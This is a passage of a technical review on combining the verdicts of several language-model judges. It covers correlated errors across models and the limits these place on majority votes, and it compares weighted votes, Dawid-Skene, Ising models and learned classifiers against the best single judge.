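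Different models appear to differ more in their answers than one model does under different instructions. In a small security audit of two C libraries, Song had three models each play attacker, defender and software architect. The average Jaccard index between sets of findings was 0.15 for two models in the same role and 0.23 for one model in two roles. But nobody checked whether the findings were real, so some of the low overlap may come from reviewers reporting different false alarms.

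### Nine judges and the best of them

In the fullest comparison of a panel with its best member, Kohli gave nine models from seven developers three sets of 1,000 items about short texts rather than code. In two of the sets, MNLI and SNLI, the judge reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. In the third, AlphaNLI, the judge chooses the more plausible of two explanations for a pair of observations. For each item, 100 people had chosen an answer, and their most common choice counted as correct.

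| | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective votes among nine judges | 2.18 | 2.35 | 2.48 |
| Accuracy of the majority vote | 72.0% | 77.7% | 88.7% |
| Accuracy of the best single judge | 71.8% | 84.2% | 91.2% |
| Accuracy of a simulated independent panel | 94.0% | 91.7% | 96.3% |

On MNLI, the panel got two more items right than the best judge, Qwen3-32B. That lead isn't evidence that the panel is better, because eleven items ended in ties that a fixed but arbitrary rule had to break. On the other two datasets, the panel did worse than its best member, by 2.5 points on AlphaNLI and 6.5 points on the other. Kohli chose the best judge using the same items, which favors that judge. Luck in that choice could account for some of the 2.5-point gap, but it can't explain a gap of 6.5 points on 1,000 items.

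The panel's majority vote was right on 72% of the MNLI items, 4.5 points more than the nine judges' average of 67.5%.

For six of the nine judges on the MNLI panel, removing that judge alone raised the panel's accuracy. The largest gain, 1.3 points, came from removing Gemini 2.5 Pro, although its own accuracy was about average. Its errors correlated with those of Claude Sonnet 4.5 (0.60) and GPT-4o (0.52), whose errors also correlated with each other (0.59). When three of nine judges err together, two more wrong votes are enough to outvote the rest.

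These three models come from three developers. The three most strongly correlated pairs on the panel were all from different developers, and pairs from the same developer were only slightly more correlated than the others, with a phi of about 0.44 compared with 0.39. Kohli also formed a panel of seven from each developer's best model. It had 1.93 effective votes, fewer than the average of 2.09 for all panels of seven. So choosing one model per developer does not guarantee that the models will make different errors.

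Changing the prompt didn't help either. On MNLI, the number of effective votes stayed between 2.15 and 2.18 when Kohli reworded the question, reversed the order of the labels or made the models' responses more random. When the judges reasoned in writing before answering, the number of effective votes fell to 1.94, and the majority's accuracy fell from 72.0% to 69.2%.

Kohli found the same pattern in a selection task, RewardBench, where the judge picks the better of two responses. The panel was right on 92.7% of the items and the best single judge on 95.5%. Weighting the votes by accuracy hardly changed the results on any of the four datasets.

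### What the simulated panel can and cannot show

The last row of the table comes from a simulation of what the nine judges would achieve together if their errors were independent. Kohli first sorted the items into three groups by how much the human annotators had disagreed. For each judge and group, Kohli counted how often the judge gave each answer when a particular answer was correct. The simulation then drew nine votes for each item independently from these frequencies and took the majority, repeating this 10,000 times per item.

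On MNLI, the real panel of nine judges was right on 72% of the items, while a simulated panel with the same individual accuracies but independent errors was right on 94%. Anyone who tested the judges separately and assumed independent errors would therefore greatly overestimate the panel's accuracy. A better choice of models can't be expected to reach 94%, because nobody has nine models with these accuracies and independent errors.

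The 22-point gap also does not show why the errors coincide. Within each of the three groups, the simulation treats all items with the same correct answer as equally hard for a given judge. Suppose the judges err independently on each item, but a group of 300 items contains 100 on which every judge errs 90% of the time and 200 on which every judge errs 5% of the time. Each judge's average error rate is 33%, and a simulation based on that average would predict that the majority of nine is wrong on 14% of the items. The majority would actually be wrong on 33%, because it would fail on practically all the hard items. Differences in difficulty alone would therefore produce a 19-point gap in this example.

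Kohli tried to account for difficulty by sorting items into ten groups instead of three. This raised the share of the gap that difficulty explained on MNLI from 6.8% to 13.5%, but at least two thirds of the gap remained unexplained on all three datasets. The groups are based on how much people disagree about each item, and an item that people agree on may still be hard for models. The remaining gap could therefore come from shared quirks of the models, difficulty that the groups fail to capture, or both. A team deciding whether to use the panel doesn't need to separate these causes, but a team trying to improve it does, because replacing some of the models can remove shared quirks but won't help with items that are hard for every model.

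Debatable labels also make errors look more correlated than they are. All nine judges were wrong on 51 MNLI items, 36 of which were among the third of items on which annotators disagreed most. On average, 35% of annotators had chosen the panel's answer on these 51 items, so some of the verdicts are defensible minority opinions. But debatable labels are not the main cause of the overlap. The panel still had only 2.67 effective votes on the 179 items where at least 80% of annotators agreed.

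Judging whether code meets its specification usually involves less opinion than judging how two sentences relate. Kohli notes that correlations between judges may differ in code review, so the figure of two effective votes should not be assumed to hold for every panel.

### More judges, newer judges and smaller ones

Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, repeated Kohli's measurement with 32 models from ten developers, including newer ones such as Claude Opus 5 and versions of GPT-5.6. On the same three datasets, the 32 judges had 1.97, 2.23 and 2.00 effective votes, fewer than Kohli's nine judges had. This implies an average phi between 0.43 and 0.49, compared with 0.33 to 0.39 for the older panel. Part of the increase may come from including up to five models from the same developer.

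An earlier study, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Elliot Kim, Avi Garg and colleagues, 2025), compared more than 350 models, mostly on multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, when two models both answered wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Two models picking wrong answers at random on a four-option question would agree only a third of the time. The 60% figure doesn't transfer to accept-or-reject verdicts, since two wrong verdicts on the same item are always identical. The study's other main finding, that larger and more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors even across developers, is more relevant to judges. One likely reason is that accurate models make few errors on easy items, so a larger share of their errors comes from items that are hard for all of them or have wrong labels.

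Building a panel from the most accurate judges can therefore add votes that don't improve its accuracy. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, the majority vote of the five most accurate judges was right on 73.3% of the MNLI items, 86.9% of the SNLI items and 93.8% of the AlphaNLI items. Adding the next two best judges lowered accuracy to 72.2% on MNLI and 85.9% on SNLI, and raised it only to 93.9% on AlphaNLI.

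Li and colleagues then searched for better panels by replacing up to two members. On the three datasets and a fourth on toxic comments, the most accurate panels they found beat the original ones by 0.7 to 2.7 percentage points. The judges they removed ranked between 1st and 7th in individual accuracy, and the replacements ranked between 11th and 32nd. A weaker judge can therefore help a panel more than a strong one that repeats the other members' errors. But Li and colleagues selected each panel from several thousand candidates using the same items they scored it on, so the gains would probably be smaller on new items. They also compared these panels with panels of the top judges, not with the best single judge.

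Small models show the same lack of improvement on a task closer to code verification. *SLMJURY* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) tested 16 open models with at most 14 billion parameters as judges. They accepted or rejected two other models' answers to questions in mathematics, science and general reasoning. The judges also saw the correct answer, which made the task easier than most verification. Each judge gave 64,824 verdicts.

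Laddha and colleagues took majority votes from all ten possible trios of their five best judges. The trios' accuracy ranged from 88.82% to 89.61%, compared with 89.55% for the most accurate single judge, Phi-4. The best trio beat Phi-4 by 0.06 percentage points, or about 39 of the 64,824 verdicts, and seven of the ten trios did worse than Phi-4 alone. Three of the five judges were versions of Phi-4 and the other two were versions of Qwen3, so this wasn't a strong test of diversity.

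Some of the errors the judges shared may have been errors in the labels. On HellaSwag, a set of questions about how a passage continues, all five judges scored between 79.4% and 79.7%, even though they were given the correct answer. Comparing an answer with the correct one should not be this hard, and five judges would seldom score so similarly by chance. The labels came from a program that extracted each answer and compared it with the reference. If the program mislabelled about a fifth of these answers, every good judge would score about 80%, and no panel could do better. Laddha and colleagues acknowledge that the program may get a small fraction of cases wrong, but they attribute the low scores to the difficulty of the questions.

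### The limit on what a larger panel can achieve

A simple model of shared difficulty explains why additional judges soon stop helping. Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, assume that judge j has a hidden score for each item:

Zⱼ = √ρ × U + √(1 − ρ) × ξⱼ

U is the item's easiness, which is the same for every judge, and ξⱼ is random variation specific to judge j on that item. Both follow a standard normal distribution, with mean 0 and variance 1. The judge errs if its score Zⱼ falls below a threshold τ, which depends on its error rate ε. For example, a judge with an error rate of 30% has a threshold of −0.524, because 30% of the distribution lies below that value. The latent correlation ρ determines how much of the score is shared between judges. They err independently when ρ is 0 and all err on the same items when ρ is 1.

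Once U is fixed, only the judges' luck varies, and luck averages out in a large panel. The share of judges that err on an item then approaches

Φ((τ − √ρ × U) / √(1 − ρ))

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution below x. This share exceeds one half whenever U is less than τ / √ρ. The majority of an unlimited panel is therefore wrong on a share of items equal to

Φ(τ / √ρ), where τ = Φ⁻¹(ε)

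For an error rate of 30% and a latent correlation of 0.5, τ / √ρ is −0.524 / 0.707 = −0.742, and 22.9% of the distribution lies below that, so even a panel of infinitely many such judges would be wrong on about 23% of the items. Turkmen and colleagues prove that no other way of combining the votes can do better if all judges are equally accurate, are equally correlated, and err equally often on true and false statements.

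The following table gives the majority's error rate for judges that each err on 30% of the items:

| Judges | Independent errors | Latent correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 3 | 22% | 27% |
| 9 | 10% | 25% |
| Unlimited | 0% | 23% |

When errors are correlated, three judges achieve almost half of the possible improvement. At this error rate, a latent correlation of 0.5 corresponds to a phi of only 0.32, so judges can be much more alike than a modest phi suggests.

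The model also comes close to Kohli's result on MNLI. Judges with an average error rate of 32.5% and a phi of 0.39 have a latent correlation of about 0.59. For these values, the formula gives a limit of 28% for the majority's error rate, and the majority of the nine judges was wrong on 28.0% of the items. The match is partly a coincidence, because the formula assumes two possible answers and an unlimited number of equally accurate judges, while MNLI has three answers and the nine judges differed in accuracy.

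At the same latent correlation, a panel reduces errors by a larger proportion when its judges are more accurate. If each judge errs on 10% of the items and the latent correlation is 0.5, the limit for the panel's error rate is 3.5%. In practice, though, accurate judges may be more alike. Turkmen and colleagues tested models that classified film reviews as positive or negative. The models had error rates between 4% and 9%, and their latent correlation averaged 0.90. At that correlation, the limit for judges with a 6% error rate is about 5%.

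On harder questions, the measured correlations were lower but the gains were still small. Turkmen and colleagues turned medical exam questions into yes-or-no questions by asking whether a given answer was correct, which makes the task similar to judging. The latent correlation between the 12 models averaged 0.55. In one representative run, the best model was wrong on 16.9% of the questions. The lowest average error rate for a panel was 16.3%, reached with five models chosen for the new information each added. When models were chosen only by accuracy, the lowest average was 17.0%. On MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, the best model was wrong on 15.0% in one run, and a panel of six selected models was wrong on 14.1% on average. These panels combined answers with a rule fitted to 80% of the questions instead of a simple majority.

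The true limit may be higher than the formula suggests. The formula assumes that item difficulty follows a bell curve, and a real dataset may contain more items that every judge gets wrong. On the medical questions, a version of the statistical model fitted to each pair of language models reproduced the number of simultaneous errors well. But a similar statistical model greatly underestimated how often all of Chen's 67 language models failed together.

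### When a panel can still be worth using

Lower cost was an early argument for panels. In *Replacing Judges with Juries*, Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues (2024) found that a panel of smaller models from different developers did better than a single large judge on six datasets and cost less. Kohli describes that study's baseline as the average individual judge and sees no contradiction with the nine-judge results. A panel can beat both a large outside model and its own average member while doing no better than its best member.

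Whether a panel saves money depends on which single judge it would replace. Three small models may well be cheaper than one very large one, but in Laddha and colleagues' tests, Phi-4 alone needed a third as many calls as the best trio and was practically as accurate.

The argument for a panel is stronger when nobody knows which judge is best. Finding out requires labelled items similar to the ones to be judged, and a team with a new kind of task may not have any. On MNLI, picking one of Kohli's nine judges at random would have given such a team an expected accuracy of 67.5%, and the weakest judge would have given it 64.4%. The majority vote reached 72.0% without any labels. A panel therefore protects the team against a bad choice, but most of that benefit disappears once the team has enough labels to identify a clearly better judge. On SNLI, a team that kept using the panel at that point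 would have lost 6.5 points of accuracy and paid for nine judges instead of one.

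## Weighting the judges and learning a combination

A majority vote counts every judge equally, even when one is much more accurate than the rest. Weighted votes and learned combinations are meant to improve on this. They need anywhere from zero to several thousand labelled items, depending on the method.

### What each verdict is worth

Suppose a judge accepts a share t of the correct items and a share f of the incorrect ones. Its acceptance is then t / f times as likely for a correct item as for an incorrect one, and its rejection is (1 − t) / (1 − f) times as likely. If the judges' errors are independent within each class, the likelihood ratio of a whole pattern of verdicts is the product of these ratios. Its logarithm is their sum, so each verdict adds a fixed amount to the item's score:

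score = log(π / (1 − π)) + log(t / f) for each judge that accepts + log((1 − t) / (1 − f)) for each judge that rejects

As before, π is the share of items that are correct, and L is how many times worse a false acceptance is than a false rejection. The best rule is to accept an item when its score exceeds log L, which is zero if both errors are equally bad.

Take one strong judge and two weak ones, with natural logarithms:

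| | Accepts correct items | Accepts incorrect items | Acceptance adds | Rejection adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong judge | 95% | 10% | +2.25 | −2.89 |
| Each weak judge | 70% | 40% | +0.56 | −0.69 |

If half the items are correct, the first term of the score is zero. When the strong judge rejects an item and both weak judges accept it, the score is −2.89 + 0.56 + 0.56 = −1.77, which means a 15% chance that the item is correct. When the strong judge accepts and both weak judges reject, the score is +0.87, which means a 70% chance. The weighted vote therefore always matches the strong judge's verdict and is right 92.5% of the time, compared with 84% for a simple majority. If fewer than about 30% of items are correct, two rejections from the weak judges outweigh the strong judge's acceptance.

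A judge's acceptance and its rejection can also differ greatly in weight. With Qwen2.5-72B, an acceptance by the generated-test judge of Bouras and colleagues adds 2.0 to the score, but a rejection subtracts only 0.05. A rejection by the written-reasoning judge subtracts 0.50, and one by the state-annotation judge subtracts 0.57. If the errors were independent, a program that passed the tests should be accepted even if both other judges rejected it, whereas a majority vote would reject it. However, the test judge accepted only about two incorrect programs, so the 2.0 is very uncertain.

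### Estimating error rates without labels

The formula needs each judge's accept rates, and a team without labels doesn't have them. Dawid and Skene published a way around this in 1979, for human observers. It works as follows:

1. Guess a label for every item, for example by majority vote.
2. Treat the guesses as true and calculate each judge's two accept rates and the share of correct items.
3. Put these rates into the score above to get a probability that each item is correct.
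4. Repeat step 2 with the probabilities as partial labels, so that an item with a probability of 80% counts as 0.8 of a correct item and 0.2 of an incorrect one. Alternate between steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

For example, suppose half of 2,000 programs are correct. Judge A is 90% accurate on both classes, judges B and C are 70% accurate, and their errors are independent. If the verdicts occur exactly as often as these rates predict, the algorithm proceeds like this:

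| | Estimated accuracy of A | Estimated accuracy of B and C | Probability that a program is correct if only A accepts it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels from majority vote | 87% | 79% | 32% |
| After one more round | 85% | 74% | 41% |
| After six more rounds | 87% | 71% | 51% |
| Final values | 90% | 70% | 62% |

The algorithm can find the better judge because A agrees with B and with C on 66% of the programs each, while B and C agree on only 58%. B and C outvote A at first, but after six more rounds A has enough weight to outvote them both. Accuracy rises from 86.8% for the majority vote to 90%, which is no better than A alone, but the algorithm found A without using any labels.

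The verdicts would be equally likely if every label were reversed and every judge were worse than chance. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) chooses the set of labels that agrees more often with the majority vote, which works only if the majority is usually right.

Two judges are too few to determine the five unknowns (two rates per judge and the share of correct items). Their verdicts form four patterns, but the shares of these patterns add up to 100%, so they supply only three independent numbers. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) combined two language-model classifiers and took its starting values from 400 human annotations. Three judges supply seven independent numbers for seven unknowns, which is just enough for the estimates but leaves none for checking whether the judges' errors are independent.

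### How shared errors create false confidence

Now suppose that B and C are the same model under two names and always give the same verdict, so that their verdict is always the majority. The algorithm sets their accuracy to 100% and A's to 66%, and further rounds change nothing, because these values fit the verdicts perfectly. It then assigns 100% probability to labels that are right only 70% of the time, although A alone would be right 90% of the time.

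Real judges are less alike than that, but the same thing happens to a lesser degree. When Kohli applied Dawid-Skene to the nine judges on MNLI, accuracy fell from 72.0% to 70.7%. All nine agreed on 319 of the 1,000 items and were wrong on 9% of those. Nine independent judges with the same accuracies would have been wrong on about 0.02%. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* points out that the algorithm can assign high probabilities to wrong labels, so its probabilities give little warning of these errors.

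A formula that assumes the judges are independent can favor the wrong label even when it uses each judge's true accept rates. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) constructs an example with three judges, two of which are very similar. For one pattern of verdicts, the formula gives a 97% probability to a label whose true probability is 4%.

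That case is extreme, because the two similar judges both do worse than chance and the pattern appears on only about one item in 400. Over all eight patterns, the published probabilities imply that the formula for independent judges is wrong on 16.2% of items and the best possible rule on 13.7%. Ignoring the shared errors therefore lowers accuracy by 2.5 percentage points in this example, much less than the single pattern suggests.

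### Adding terms for pairs of judges

Balasubramanian and colleagues replace the independence assumption with an Ising model, which physicists developed to describe magnets whose atoms influence their neighbours. Within each class, the probability of a pattern of verdicts is proportional to

exp(sum of hⱼ over the judges that accept + sum of Wⱼₖ over the pairs that both accept)

The number hⱼ describes how readily judge j accepts items. Wⱼₖ is positive if judges j and k accept the same items more often than their separate tendencies imply, and negative if less often. These numbers may differ between correct and incorrect items.

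An item's score is again a sum. Each acceptance adds the difference between the judge's h for correct items and its h for incorrect ones, and each pair of acceptances adds the corresponding difference in W. If W is the same in both classes, the pair terms cancel and leave an ordinary weighted vote, though its weights may differ from those for independent judges.

If the pair terms differ between the classes, agreement can mean different things for correct and incorrect items. Suppose judges 2 and 3 each accept 60% of the correct items and 40% of the incorrect ones, in these combinations:

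| Judges 2 and 3 | Share of correct items | Share of incorrect items | Likelihood ratio | Ratio if they were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both accept | 25% | 35% | 0.71 | 2.25 |
| Exactly one accepts | 70% | 10% | 7 | 1 |
| Both reject | 5% | 55% | 0.09 | 0.44 |

Two judges might behave this way if a reassuring comment leads both to accept bad programs, while they reject good programs for different reasons. The pair term is −2.3 among correct items and 4.3 among incorrect ones, so when both judges accept, the score is about 6.6 lower than it would be if their acceptances were counted separately.

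Judge 1 has the same accept rates but is independent of the other two. Suppose it rejects an item that judges 2 and 3 accept. The formula for independent judges gives a ratio of 2.25 × 0.4 / 0.6 = 1.5, which means a 60% probability that the item is correct if the classes are equal. Replacing 2.25 with the true ratio of 0.71 lowers that probability to 32%. A majority vote and the weighted vote both accept the item, but the Ising model rejects it.

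Like Dawid-Skene, the method needs no labels, because it alternates between estimating them and fitting the model. But it has many more unknowns. If the pair terms differ by class, the method has 43 unknowns for six judges, compared with 13 for Dawid-Skene. For three judges it has 13, and the pattern shares supply only seven numbers from which to estimate them. By this count, a team would need at least five judges, or some labels, to estimate separate pair terms for each class.

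Balasubramanian and colleagues tested six judges on three tasks, none about code. The judges decided whether a passage answers a question, whether a comment is toxic and whether a news summary is accurate. The models learned from between 1,000 and 3,000 unlabelled items. The table shows accuracy in percent.

| Task | Majority vote | Weighted vote | Ising, same pair terms in both classes | Ising, separate pair terms |
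|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 80 | 82 | 88 | 90 |
| Toxicity | 69 | 72 | 77 | 79 |
| Summaries | 60 | 61 | 64 | 68 |

In a later conference poster with ten judges, Balasubramanian and colleagues report 91%, 79% and 80% for the Ising model with separate pair terms, against 82%, 69% and 74% for the weighted vote. These are large gains over voting, but neither the poster nor the earlier paper gives the accuracy of the best single judge. About half of the summaries were correct, so 61% is a poor result for a panel that included Claude Sonnet 4.5. That model alone might well have beaten the weighted vote, and possibly the Ising model too.

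Another approach is to look for causes that affect all the judges, such as a preference for long answers, instead of modelling each pair of judges. *From Many Voices to One* (2025) introduced a method of this kind, CARE, and reports that it reduced the error of the combined scores by up to 25%.

### Weights from labelled items

With labelled items, one can measure the judges' accuracy directly. But in a small sample a judge can make no mistakes, and it would then get an infinite weight. Li (2026), in *Calibrate, Don't Curate*, avoids this by adding one right and one wrong verdict to each judge's record. A judge that was right on all ten items gets a weight of log(11 / 1) = 2.4, and an untested judge gets log(1 / 1) = 0. A judge that is wrong more often than right gets a negative weight, so its votes count in reverse.

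In Li's tests, panels of 38 to 174 judges chose the better of two answers. Keeping only the most accurate judges could improve accuracy, but keeping all of them usually gave better probability estimates after a further correction fitted to labelled data. A weak judge's disagreement can suggest that an item is hard, even if its vote shouldn't change the verdict. The decision to drop weak judges therefore depends partly on whether a team needs verdicts or probabilities.

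Kohli tested Dawid-Skene and two kinds of weights fitted to labelled items. The first kind is based on each judge's accuracy. The second also uses the correlations between the judges' errors, to spread the weight over judges that don't tend to make the same mistakes. The table shows accuracy in percent.

| | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 72.0 | 77.7 | 88.7 | 92.7 |
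| Dawid-Skene | 70.7 | 77.6 | 89.5 | 92.7 |
| Accuracy weights | 72.2 | 77.7 | 88.7 | 92.7 |
| Correlation weights | 72.4 | 78.4 | 86.2 | 94.1 |
| Best single judge | 71.8 | 84.2 | 91.2 | 95.5 |
| Simulated independent panel | 94.0 | 91.7 | 96.3 | 99.5 |

Dawid-Skene and the accuracy weights closed at most 11% of the gap between the majority vote and the simulated independent panel. The correlation weights closed 21% of that gap on RewardBench but did worse than the majority vote on AlphaNLI. On every dataset except MNLI, the best single judge beat all of these methods.

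The accuracy weights were unlikely to change the results on MNLI, because the judges were all between 64.4% and 71.8% accurate and so had nearly equal weights. The five weakest judges had a combined weight of 3.30 and the four strongest 2.78, so four judges could never outvote five. The weights could matter only when no answer had five votes.

### Correcting a model's overall score

Labels can also help a panel estimate how good a model's output is overall, which is easier than judging each item correctly. In *Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025), 14 models wrote feedback on 366 incorrect Python programs by high-school students, then judged whether each comment was valid. People labelled the roughly 6,000 comments written by six of the models and found about 7.5% invalid. Most judges accepted more than 96% of the valid comments but rejected fewer than 25% of the invalid ones.

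The aim was to estimate each model's share of valid comments. The largest error was 17.6 percentage points for a single judge and 14.8 for a majority vote, or 4.8 after the researchers repaired badly formatted verdicts. Letting any four of the 14 judges veto a comment brought the largest error down to 2.8 points. The researchers needed labels to find that four was the best number.

The error of 2.8 points is a poor guide to how well the veto rule classifies individual comments. The rule accepted 95.5% of the valid comments and rejected 30.9% of the invalid ones. If 92.5% of the comments are valid, it wrongly rejects 4.2% of all comments and wrongly accepts 5.2%. These errors nearly cancel out, so the estimated share of valid comments is one point too high. But the rule is right on 90.7% of the comments, whereas accepting every comment would be right on 92.5%, and almost two thirds of its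 rejections are mistaken.

Shared errors explain much of this. If each judge independently rejected 4% of the valid comments and 25% of the invalid ones, a veto by four would reject 0.2% of the valid comments and 48% of the invalid ones. The real panel rejected 4.5% and 31%. More than a quarter of the invalid comments were accepted by all 14 judges, so no veto threshold could have rejected them.

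The second method corrects the estimate directly. If a share g of a model's comments is valid, a judge should accept g × t + (1 − g) × f of them. Solving for g gives

g = (share accepted − f) / (t − f)

For a judge with t = 96% and f = 75% that accepts 94% of a model's comments, the estimate is 0.19 / 0.21 = 90%. The denominator is Youden's J, which is small for a weak judge, so dividing by it magnifies errors. Here, an error of one percentage point in the accepted share changes the estimate by almost five points. Jain, Ahmed and colleagues therefore fitted all the judges and models together, with 42 unknowns and 196 observed shares, and used the human labels to anchor the fit.

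Without labels, this method's error was 15.8 points. With labels for five models, its error on the sixth was 1.2 points, averaged over the six ways of leaving one model out. The 2.8 is the largest of six errors, not an average, so the improvement from 2.8 to 1.2 may be smaller than it looks. The method also assumes that a judge has the same accept rates for every model's output. This can be far from true, since one judge's J doubled on one model's queries in Ullah and Serwadda's database queries.

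### A classifier that also reads the item

The largest measured gain from a learned combination comes from accounting. In *IFRS Compliance Verification*, Akasukpe, Yang and colleagues (2026) paired paragraphs from the International Financial Reporting Standards with passages from companies' financial statements. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro labelled each pair compliant, non-compliant or not applicable. The models disagreed on 8,839 of 20,000 pairs, and human analysts settled the labels for 8,837 of these.

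The main measure is weighted F1, which averages the F1 scores for the three answers, weighted by how common each answer is. Plain accuracy would be misleading because 73.9% of the disputed pairs were "not applicable", so always giving that answer would be slightly more accurate than Gemini, the best single model, which was right on 73.7%.

| Method | Human labels needed | Weighted F1 |
|---|---|---|
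| Majority vote | None | 0.671 |
| Dawid-Skene | None | 0.671 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro alone | None | 0.713 |
| MACE, the best label-free combination | None | 0.722 |
| Classifier using the models' outputs | About 7,000 | 0.727 |
| Classifier using the outputs and the text | About 7,000 | 0.817 |
| Always choosing a model that is right, if there is one | All | 0.949 |

Voting did worse than Gemini because GPT-4.1 answered "not complied" on 95.5% of the disputed pairs, although that was correct for only 15.8% of them. Dawid-Skene could not correct for this. Akasukpe and colleagues think there were too few models to estimate so many error rates. MACE, which estimates only one reliability value per model, did slightly better.

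The classifier consists of several hundred small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. Its input includes 29 numbers that summarise the models' stated probabilities and 1,536 numbers that represent the text of the requirement and the passage. Akasukpe and colleagues trained it on four fifths of the labelled pairs and tested it on the remaining fifth, rotating which fifth they held out.

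This result is compatible with Kohli's, because the methods Kohli tested used only the judges' votes and labels, not the text of the items. When the accounting classifier had only the models' outputs, it beat Gemini by only 1.4 points, even with thousands of labels. Nearly all of the remaining gain came from the text, which can show where each model tends to go wrong. The text also lets the classifier predict the answer itself, so it partly acts as a fourth judge. A small language model that Akasukpe and colleagues trained on the task reached 0.755, also better than Gemini and every label-free combination.

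The two studies also measure progress against different ceilings, so their percentages can't be meaningfully compared. The classifier closed 42% of the gap between MACE and a perfect choice among the three models, while Kohli's 11% refers to the gap between a majority vote and a simulated panel with independent errors.

The classifier may score below 0.817 on new documents. Passages and requirements appear in several pairs, so it had often been trained on the same requirement and could learn which answer usually goes with it. The labels are also uncertain. Three analysts independently labelled 161 pairs, and any two of them agreed only 65.8% of the time on average.

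Labelling only the disputed items can also make the results worse. Akasukpe and colleagues added these labels to a method that normally adjusts each model's confidence without any. Up to 1,000 labels made no difference, but 2,000 lowered the method's weighted F1 from 0.672 to 0.582, and 5,000 lowered it to 0.513. With that many labels, the method fitted the models' confidence to the hardest cases. The classifier, trained only on disputed pairs, also disagreed with about a third of the labels on which all three models had agreed. Nobody has checked those labels, so it is unclear whether the classifier or the models were right.

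Akasukpe and colleagues do not report a classifier that combines the text with Gemini's output alone, so it is unclear how much of the gain a team could get by training a classifier to correct its best model, without using the other two.

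## What to do when the judges disagree

Voting rules and learned combinations give a verdict on every item. A team can instead accept the verdicts on which its judges agree and spend more effort on the rest. Whether this helps depends on how often the judges are right when they agree, and on whether anyone can settle the disputed items more accurately than the best judge.

### Accuracy on the agreed items

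Kohli's nine judges all gave the same answer on 319 of the 1,000 MNLI items. The table compares the majority vote with the best single judge, Qwen3-32B, on these items and on the other 681.

| | Items | Majority vote right | Best judge right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimous items | 319 | 290 (90.9%) | 290 (90.9%) |
| Disputed items | 681 | 430 (63.1%) | 428 (62.8%) |
| All items | 1,000 | 720 (72.0%) | 718 (71.8%) |

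When all nine judges agree, each has given the panel's answer, so even the weakest judge was right on 290 of the 319 unanimous items. This 90.9% accuracy therefore does not show that voting improves classification. Voting can change the result only on disputed items, so the panel's two-item lead over the best judge comes entirely from those.

The unanimous items are probably easier for any judge, which would explain the higher accuracy. People also disagreed more on the items that split the judges, although the rank correlation was only 0.30. Agreement among judges is therefore one way to find easy items, but a single judge's confidence might work too. Showing that the other eight judges were worth their cost would require comparing accuracy on the 319 unanimous items with accuracy on the 319 items on which one judge was most confident.

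Some errors produce no disagreement. All nine judges got 51 items wrong, and on 29 of those they gave the same wrong answer. On the other 22 they split between the two wrong answers, which at least signals a problem. With accept-or-reject verdicts, they would have been unanimous on all 51, because only one wrong answer would have been possible.

### How well agreement predicts correctness

Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, measured how often a model is right when its repeated answers agree. In a graduate course, 53 participants put questions to three sizes of GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, and collected 50 answers to each question. The questions came from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions, and AIME, a mathematics competition. Agreement is the share of the 50 answers that match the most common one. The models answered questions instead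 of judging programs, but a judge that checks one program 50 times produces the same kind of data.

Higher agreement went with more correct majority answers in every comparison, but the rank correlations were only 0.20 to 0.59. On GPQA, the largest model had the weakest correlation. The last column of this table follows from the others:

| Model | Majority right, all questions | Questions with at least 80% agreement | Majority right on those | Majority right on the rest |
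|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 40% | 50% | 50% | 30% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 52% | 62% | 64% | 32% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, written reasoning | 58% | 59% | 72% | 38% |
| GPT-4.1 | 48% | 77% | 52% | 35% |

GPT-4.1 reached 80% agreement with itself most often, but its majority answer was wrong in 48% of those cases. Trusting only its high-agreement answers would raise accuracy by four points, compared with 14 points for the mini model with written reasoning. In a smaller check on 48 questions, Claude Opus 4.7 reached 80% agreement on 88% of them and was wrong on 36% of those. Claude Sonnet 4.6 agreed with itself less often and was wrong on only 20% of its high-agreement answers. Newer models may have different error rates, but if a model almost always agrees with itself, its agreement will still be of little help in deciding which answers to doubt.

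In *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (2026), Zhang, Tang and colleagues reanalysed the GPT-4.1 data to find out why wrong answers agree so strongly. For each question, they estimated from other runs which wrong answers the model favoured, then simulated independent answers with the same preferences. When the majority was wrong, the simulation reproduced 81% to 93% of the observed agreement on GPQA and 59% to 78% on AIME. For five open models, it reproduced practically all of that agreement on both benchmarks.

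Questions that attract one particular wrong answer can explain most of the false consensus. Agreement is still somewhat informative. When a correct majority answer was randomly paired with a wrong one, the correct answer had higher agreement in 61% to 85% of pairs.

Agreement is more dependable as a signal to stop collecting answers. When Ding simulated stopping at a consensus, the average number of answers fell from 50 to 19.8 and the error rate stayed the same. Panels can also save calls this way. *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (Shaik, Gomes and colleagues, 2026) used three judges to check whether answers about office documents stated particular facts. Depending on the pair, two judges agreed on 78% to 89% of the facts, which settled the majority verdict without the third. Calling the third judge only for the remaining 11% to 22% would take about 2.1 to 2.2 calls per fact instead of three,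 with the same final verdicts.

### When the popular answer is wrong

In *Wisdom and Delusion of LLM Ensembles for Code Generation and Repair*, Vallecillos-Ruiz, Hort and Moonen (2025) show how choosing code by consensus can select a mistake that several models share. Ten open models wrote programs or bug fixes for three benchmarks. The number of problems that at least one model solved was up to 83% higher than the number the best model solved alone.

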